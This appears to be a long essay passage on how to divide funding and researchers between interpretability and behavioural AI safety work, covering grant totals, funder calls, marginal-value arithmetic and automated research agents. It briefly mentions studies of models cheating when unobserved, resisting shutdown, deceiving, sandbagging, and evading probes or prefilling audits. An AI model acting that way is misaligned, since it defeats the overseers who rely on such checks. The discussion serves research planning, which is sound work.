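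A benchmark like Princeton's measures how many programming tasks an agent completes under fixed conditions. A researcher in model psychology might instead test whether an agent cheats more on the same task when it isn't warned that someone will review the code. The benchmark could supply the tasks for this experiment, but its score wouldn't show why the agent cheated.

The two types of work also serve different purposes. A laboratory or government may use a capability score to decide how dangerous a model could be, and a behavioural experiment to judge what the model is likely to do with its abilities. defun complained that at least two of the benchmark grants went to professors who were developing agents, and so might make models more capable. Whether or not that criticism is fair, it would make little sense if applied to an experiment on why a model resists shutdown.

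The 68% figure does not measure how much Open Philanthropy spent on behavioural research. The true share could have been close to zero, or both the evaluation grants and the other grants could have included some behavioural research. The classification is also rough. It took a few hours, relied mostly on grant names and, according to the post, definitely contains errors.

According to the same post, funding for everything except evaluations fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83% in two years. The 2024 figure seems to be scaled up from the total for the first ten months. Grants are irregular, and a single $10 million award in November would have roughly doubled it. The figures are reasonable evidence that technical work other than evaluations was receiving much less, but they don't show how much of the fall was in interpretability.

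Money for training researchers is also hard to assign to a method. The post found that most technical funding went to what it calls investment, such as training programmes, forecasting and evaluations, rather than to research that directly makes systems safer. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* says that graduates of MATS and similar programmes have contributed to interpretability, evaluations and work on loss of control. MATS trains more than 100 aspiring researchers a year, and a funder can't know when it makes a grant how many of them will choose interpretability.

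### What recent calls ask for

Calls for proposals show a funder's preferences more clearly than totals do. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, invited proposals by 26 May for a pilot programme in interpretability. It offered $300,000 to $1 million each for projects lasting one to three years. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year including overheads, the largest award would pay for five years of one person's work. Schmidt Sciences said it might invest significantly more if it saw signs of meaningful progress.

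The Schmidt Sciences call covers a small part of interpretability. Projects must help to detect deceptive behaviour in language models, steer models away from it, or apply such methods in practice. Schmidt Sciences wants tools that outperform baselines that have no access to the weights. It excludes work on the training objectives of sparse autoencoders unless the researchers also measure the effect on monitoring or steering. It also excludes general-purpose auditing and predicting how models will generalise, unless the project is explicitly connected to deception.

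These conditions favour probes and steering, though Schmidt Sciences also accepts mechanistic analysis that leads to better detection or control. Behavioural testing appears mainly as a baseline, so a team could more easily win a grant for a probe that beats a set of well-designed questions than for improving the questions. Schmidt Sciences welcomes negative results showing that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats steering based on interpretability, which is unusual for a programme meant to promote interpretability.

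The condition on autoencoders is close to the advice Smith and colleagues gave a year earlier. It should prevent funders from paying for years of work that improves reconstruction scores but helps nobody. It would also exclude someone whose method might need ten years to beat a probe, because the longest project lasts three years.

A broader call from Schmidt Sciences, the Science of Trustworthy AI, had a deadline nine days earlier and offered awards of up to $5 million. One of its stated aims is to characterise and forecast misalignment, including why current safety measures still produce models whose goals fail in new situations. A large behavioural study or an experiment on training data could fit this aim and receive up to five times the maximum award in the interpretability call. But the maximum award doesn't show which area will receive more in total, since that depends on how many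 proposals succeed.

Some government money reaches researchers through calls for proposals run jointly with private funders. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* describes a call worth about $10 million for research on the risks from large numbers of AI agents interacting. The funders are Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. The deadline is 8 August 2026. A study of how the agents in the Hugging Face attack organised themselves would fit the call well, but an analysis of the circuit one model uses for addition would not.

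Governments also support research by employing people, such as the UK AI Security Institute staff who ran the sandbagging game. Arb Research names the institute as a funder of lie detectors and the US National Science Foundation as a funder of work on extracting knowledge that models don't state, but gives no amount for either.

### Totals that nobody can divide by method

AI safety has much more money in 2026 than it did when Open Philanthropy made those evaluation grants. The table gives rough estimates, based mostly on public information, for six of the largest funders.

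| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Including five smaller funders, the totals are roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving counts only public grants from two of its funds. The 2026 figure for Longview is double the rise in the total on its website over the first half of the year, from $89 million to $266 million. Some money may be counted twice, because these organisations make grants to or through one another.

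These totals cover far more than technical research, of which the study of trained models is only a part. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, prioritises efforts to restrict AI, such as certification for data centres and liability laws. The share that went to interpretability cannot be determined from the published totals. It would be $18 million at 1% of the $1.8 billion, or $180 million at 10%.

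Applying the 2024 percentages to the newer totals would be a mistake. The $28 million covered only one funder's technical grants over ten months, and much of it was awarded through a single call for benchmarks. The $400 million that Coefficient Giving gave in 2025 covers AI safety in general. A new call can also change the mix within a year.

Funding figures for particular methods are rare, and the amounts are small. Arb Research reports more than $1 million from Coefficient Giving for work on emergent misalignment. For research on models' values, it mentions $289,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs. It describes the funders of sparse coding as "everyone, roughly" and names none for reverse engineering.

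Even a complete list of grants wouldn't show how much a project that combines several methods spent on each. Two identical projects could also have very different cash budgets, because Schmidt Sciences lets applicants choose between money for computing and time on its own machines.

The largest omission is probably what laboratories and universities spend on their own staff. At the $200,000 a year assumed earlier, the 100–200 FTEs in reverse engineering would cost $20–40 million a year, and salaries at the leading laboratories are much higher. In the first ten months of 2024, Open Philanthropy's grants for all technical work other than evaluations totalled about $9 million. The comparison is loose because the years differ, but it suggests that the largest funder's grants pay for only a small part of reverse engineering. Arb Research puts Google DeepMind's explicit spending in 2024 at £1.3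 billion. That figure excludes most of the laboratory's costs, such as computing for Gemini, and Arb has no figure for how much of the £1.3 billion went to interpretability.

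## Rules for deciding where the next researcher should go

Figures on staffing and grants show where people work now, but not where one more person would do the most good. A method can be valuable overall and still gain little from another researcher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people working on method X have raised the share of dangerous faults that developers catch by 40 percentage points, and that 10 people working on method Y have raised it by 2. X has achieved twice as much per person. But if the easy discoveries in X are gone, the next person there might add 0.05 points, while the next person on Y might add 0.15. A funder with one salary to pay should choose Y. Moving people from X to Y would also help, until one more person would add as much to X as to Y.

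Nanda said in his interview with Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability still needed people but was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. Both can be true, because one field can have useful work for a newcomer while another has more.

### What a second method adds

Another invented example shows why it matters whether two methods find the same faults. Behavioural audits catch 70 of every 100 faults in new models, and a larger budget would raise that to 75. The same money could instead pay for an internal method that catches a share q of the 30 faults the audits miss. Together, the two would catch 70 + 30q faults, which is more than 75 only if q is greater than one sixth, or about 17%.

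The share q can differ greatly from the internal method's success rate on its own. The table compares two internal methods that take the same amount of research effort.

| Use of the money | Faults found on its own | Faults added to the original 70 | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| More behavioural audits | 75 | 5 | 75 |
| Internal method A | 60 | 3 | 73 |
| Internal method B | 20 | 10 | 80 |

Method A finds three times as many faults as method B, but the audits already catch nearly all the faults that A finds. The money is therefore better spent on B.

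If the internal method were just as likely to find a fault that the audits miss as one that they catch, q would equal its success rate on its own. Any method that found more than 17% of all faults would then be worth adding. Real methods are probably less independent than this. Some faults are hard for every method to find, as the best-hidden planted faults were, and this lowers q. Faults that are hidden in a model's answers but visible in its activations would raise q. Nanda's case for combining several imperfect methods also depends on how independent the methods are.

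Counting faults also treats them as equally serious. If the extra faults that the internal method finds would each do three times as much harm as those the extra audits find, the method needs to find only one in 18 of the missed faults to be the better choice. False alarms make the method less useful, because investigators have to spend time on each one.

The auditing games provide some of the evidence needed to estimate q. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent could always chat with the target model, so its results show what each tool added to chat. But a developer would start with the best behavioural tools, so she would need to know what an internal tool adds to those.

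### Judging projects by tasks on today's models

Nobody can measure q on models that don't exist yet, so researchers need another way to choose projects now. Google DeepMind recommends pragmatic interpretability, which means using whatever method makes progress on a well-chosen task. A researcher looks for problems where she has a comparative advantage. For people trained to study model internals, these include problems that require altering activations or investigating one strange behaviour at length.

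She then names a "North Star", a goal that would help with future AI systems, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. Since she can't study those systems yet, she chooses a proxy task, which is a measurable stand-in for the goal on today's models. A good proxy task is one where success would convince her that she had moved closer to the goal. She tries prompting, probes and steering first, and develops a more complicated method only if those fail.

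Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to this view partly through its work on sparse autoencoders. It had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. The team says it learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders could make any activation interpretable, because nobody knew how much a given reduction in error mattered. It learned much more from trying practical tasks.

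One project the team supervised started from a proxy task. The researchers had to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations. The same technique can prevent emergent misalignment.

A proxy task can also test understanding. In another project, researchers studied what a model learns from being trained to reason. They compared a reasoning model with its base model and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could also do this reasonably well once it had the word "Wait". The researchers then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only decided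 when to go back. The hybrid recovered much of the reasoning model's performance, which is good evidence that training had largely taught the model when to use an ability it already had.

The second project began with curiosity. Google DeepMind accepts this, but suggests exploring for about two weeks and then looking for a task that could confirm the idea. Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more loosely and uses such tasks mainly as a final check. In one project, the team spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the assistant's character. Google DeepMind thinks this freedom suits people with exceptional judgement and early access to new models, but not most researchers. The best rule for the next researcher therefore depends partly on her judgement and where she works.

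### Aiming for complete understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends ambitious interpretability, the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, which Google DeepMind's team gave up. Gao was the first author of OpenAI's weight-sparse study but wrote the article in a personal capacity. Gao gives two reasons to want this full understanding.

A model's behaviour often fits several explanations, for example when researchers suspect it of scheming. Gao compares behavioural experiments to finding a bug by adding print statements to a program. Each run gives the programmer a few clues, which she may misread. When she opens a debugger, she can see at once that several of her assumptions were wrong.

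The other reason is that future AI will probably differ from current models. A developer who knows why a safety technique works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working. Gao thinks that many pragmatic techniques will certainly fail at some point, and that their users hope the techniques will last long enough.

Gao agrees with Google DeepMind that a field needs feedback, but would get it from increasingly strict tests of explanations. To test a feature, researchers use their description of it to predict when it will be active, then replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones. If the description is right, the model should work as well as before. To test a circuit, they replace activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the model still performs the task. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests that Gao and others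 can devise, so researchers use weaker tests and try to work up to those.

Researchers have made progress on the weaker tests. A well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, to explain one simple behaviour, and it left out the MLP blocks. In weight-sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of similar complexity. The comparison is loose, because researchers trained the weight-sparse models to be readable. Gao hopes this work will lead to a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and that patterns found there would make GPT-2 easier to explain.

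A commenter on Gao's article objected, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott did, that models contain too much detail for anyone to understand fully. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers settle for well-supported answers to particular questions. The commenter still wanted most of these projects to continue, because they could provide new tools and might apply to very different systems.

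Google DeepMind's complaint about reconstruction error also applies to Gao's tests. A circuit for closing quotation marks could pass all of them without making any model safer, and nobody knows what score would be enough to rule out scheming. When every technique scores zero, there is plenty of room for progress, as Gao says, but a funder can't tell which technique is closest to passing.

### Projects that a baseline would eliminate

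Pragmatic interpretability has the opposite weakness. Studying a model's internals takes computing power and many hours of analysis, and the result is then compared with that of a prompt that took a minute to write. If only the method that performs better gets more funding, researchers will drop work that taught them something about models but didn't improve the chosen measure.

Richard, a commenter responding to Google DeepMind, made a broader version of this objection. He argued that people can almost never predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that undirected curiosity had also produced the AI systems people now worry about.

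*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) also defends open-ended research, using the example of Venetian glassmaking. By 1600, the city's craftsmen were making spectacles, a practical invention. Galileo then ground lenses from Venetian glass and increased the telescope's magnification from threefold to about twentyfold. He showed the Venetian senators distant ships, and they doubled his salary. He also pointed the telescope at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

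A reader objected that Galileo had not acted from idle curiosity, because he had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the article. The corrected story is closer to Google DeepMind's advice, since Galileo was interested in a particular theory that his observations could test. The example is also selective, because we have forgotten most people whose curiosity led nowhere.

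Bau and Google DeepMind also have different goals. Google DeepMind's priority is to make advanced AI safe. Bau thinks helping people understand the world matters more than detecting deception, and wants to know what thinking is. Perfect estimates of how much each method contributes to safety would not settle that disagreement.

Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to do it, but argues that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. Its rule about baselines is also narrower than critics suggest. A new method has to be compared with simpler ones, but a project that offers understanding mainly needs to make a prediction that could have failed. The hybrid reasoning model passed this kind of test. These points answer much of the objection, though not for a method still years from making a useful prediction.

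*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier piece, proposes a more permissive rule. Research should either show increasing success on some task or have a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful, though some money can go to very speculative projects that have neither. This rule would let Gao's programme continue without a practical result, but it doesn't determine how large the programme should be. Google DeepMind finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded, and the available headcounts are too rough to settle the question.

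Proxy tasks can also favour methods that will later stop working. One commenter expects prefilling, which does well in today's audits, to be less effective on more capable models that can detect it. Researchers could test this now by telling a model about the technique and seeing whether it still reveals the information it is hiding. Internal signals can stop working once developers train against them, as Amodei warned. A commenter on Gao's article hoped that complete understanding, if anyone achieves it in time, would let developers correct the cause of a problem instead of training against the signal.

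### Whether the work arrives in time

A simple estimate of a project's value is

value = chance of success × chance that a success arrives in time × payoff

A project finishes "in time" if it finishes before the arrival of the AI systems it is supposed to make safer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a long project needs eight years, has a 20% chance of success and would be worth 100 units, while a short project needs two years, has a 60% chance of success and would be worth 20. The table shows how the value of each project depends on when someone expects dangerous AI.

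| Expected arrival of dangerous AI | Long project in time | Value of long project | Short project in time | Value of short project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 80% | 16 | 95% | 11.4 |
| Early | 20% | 4 | 80% | 9.6 |

The long project is clearly better if dangerous AI arrives late, and the short one is more than twice as good if it arrives early. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely would value the long project at 10 and the short one at 10.5. So two people who agree about the quality of both projects can still rank them differently if they disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive.

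Google DeepMind wants its work to produce useful results within about ten years, and especially values those that come within two to five. It thinks the possibility that dangerous models arrive early deserves extra weight, because that is the most important case to influence and because today's models would then be better stand-ins for them. It accepts that people who are confident such models will arrive late will find its argument less urgent.

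The formula undervalues long projects that produce something useful along the way. If the long project had a 50% chance of producing, in time, a tool worth 10 units, that would add 5 to its value, raising its total with early arrival from 4 to 9, almost level with the short project. A funder should therefore ask what a long project will have produced after two years, even if it is very unlikely to be finished by then.

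### Research by AI agents

A long project might also take less time if AI agents could do much of the work. One defender of ambitious interpretability, commenting on Gao's article, wrote that a research programme is promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. In the invented example, suppose automation raised the long project's chance of finishing in time from 20% to 55%, and the short project's from 80% to 90%. The long project would then be worth 11 and the short one 10.8, so the long project would be slightly better even if dangerous AI arrived early. But automation may also speed up the development of dangerous AI, which would cancel some of this gain.

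Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed people on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether agents could reduce ten faults in models, including deception and flattery, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and learned from one another's results for up to 48 hours. The agents had to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks without damaging its general abilities.

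The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while people closed 20%. The agents also beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which the researchers had collected human ideas.

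The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, but couldn't revise it after seeing results. A method scored zero if even one benchmark didn't improve, which is a harsh standard for a first attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

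The cost difference is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, roughly the price of six and a half hours of one researcher's time, excluding the computing needed to train the models. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

This study tested ways of fixing known faults rather than understanding models. The agents succeeded because they had several good benchmarks, and improving only one did not produce a general fix. Automation should therefore help most with proxy tasks that already have reliable scores. Ambitious interpretability could benefit too, and Gao wants researchers to design good interpretability metrics and then improve on them. But if every technique scores zero on a test, an agent can't use it to judge which of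 its attempts was better.

If agents can do more of the search for promising methods, the next human researcher may be most useful designing the measures that agents try to score better on. That could mean building a harder auditing game or finding out whether a feature's label is correct. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

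People would also have to check the agents' explanations. Barez and colleagues warn that one model's systematic mistakes could affect every feature it labels, and that people may trust a polished report too much. They suggest that human experts review a random sample of, for example, 5%. This would catch common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. If 20 of 10,000 explanations contained the same serious error, a 5% sample would miss all of them about 36% of the time.

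### Estimating the gain before spending the money

Barez and colleagues compare six research programmes, which they call orientations. The table gives their ratings on three criteria that matter for dividing effort.

| Orientation | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental (how abilities form in training) | Long | Low | Unknown |
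| Across time (predicting and shaping behaviour through training) | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective (models explaining themselves) | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Short | Medium | Low |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The high rating for ambitious interpretability describes only how well the approach would resist deception if it worked, because nobody has a complete explanation of a large model. A funder would have to multiply that benefit by the chance that the approach succeeds and the chance that it arrives in time, as in the earlier formula.

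Barez and colleagues recommend pragmatic work for teams that want immediate safety improvements, and ambitious work for teams that want a long-term guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent. This helps a researcher who already knows her goal, but not a funder who has to divide money between the goals. Barez and colleagues leave that division as an open question, though they say investment should be spread across fields, including interpretability, behavioural evaluation, training and monitoring.

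Barez and colleagues also warn that spending on mechanistic interpretability could delay other protections. If developers spent heavily on explaining models and neglected behavioural safeguards, their systems could end up less safe. Waiting for complete understanding before releasing a model would also delay useful applications and the evidence that comes from real use. They therefore advise investors to estimate, before making a large investment in mechanistic interpretability, how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the same resources.

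A funder could make this estimate for an existing internal method by piloting it on faults that the best behavioural tools had missed. The pilot would have to be fairly large. If the method found 5 of 30 missed faults, the estimate of q would be exactly the one sixth needed in the earlier example, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 34%. With 50 out of 300, the range would narrow to about 13% to 21%, which still includes the threshold. An ambitious project can't be piloted this way until it produces a method to test, so funders have to rely on people's judgement of its chances and on what it produces along the way.
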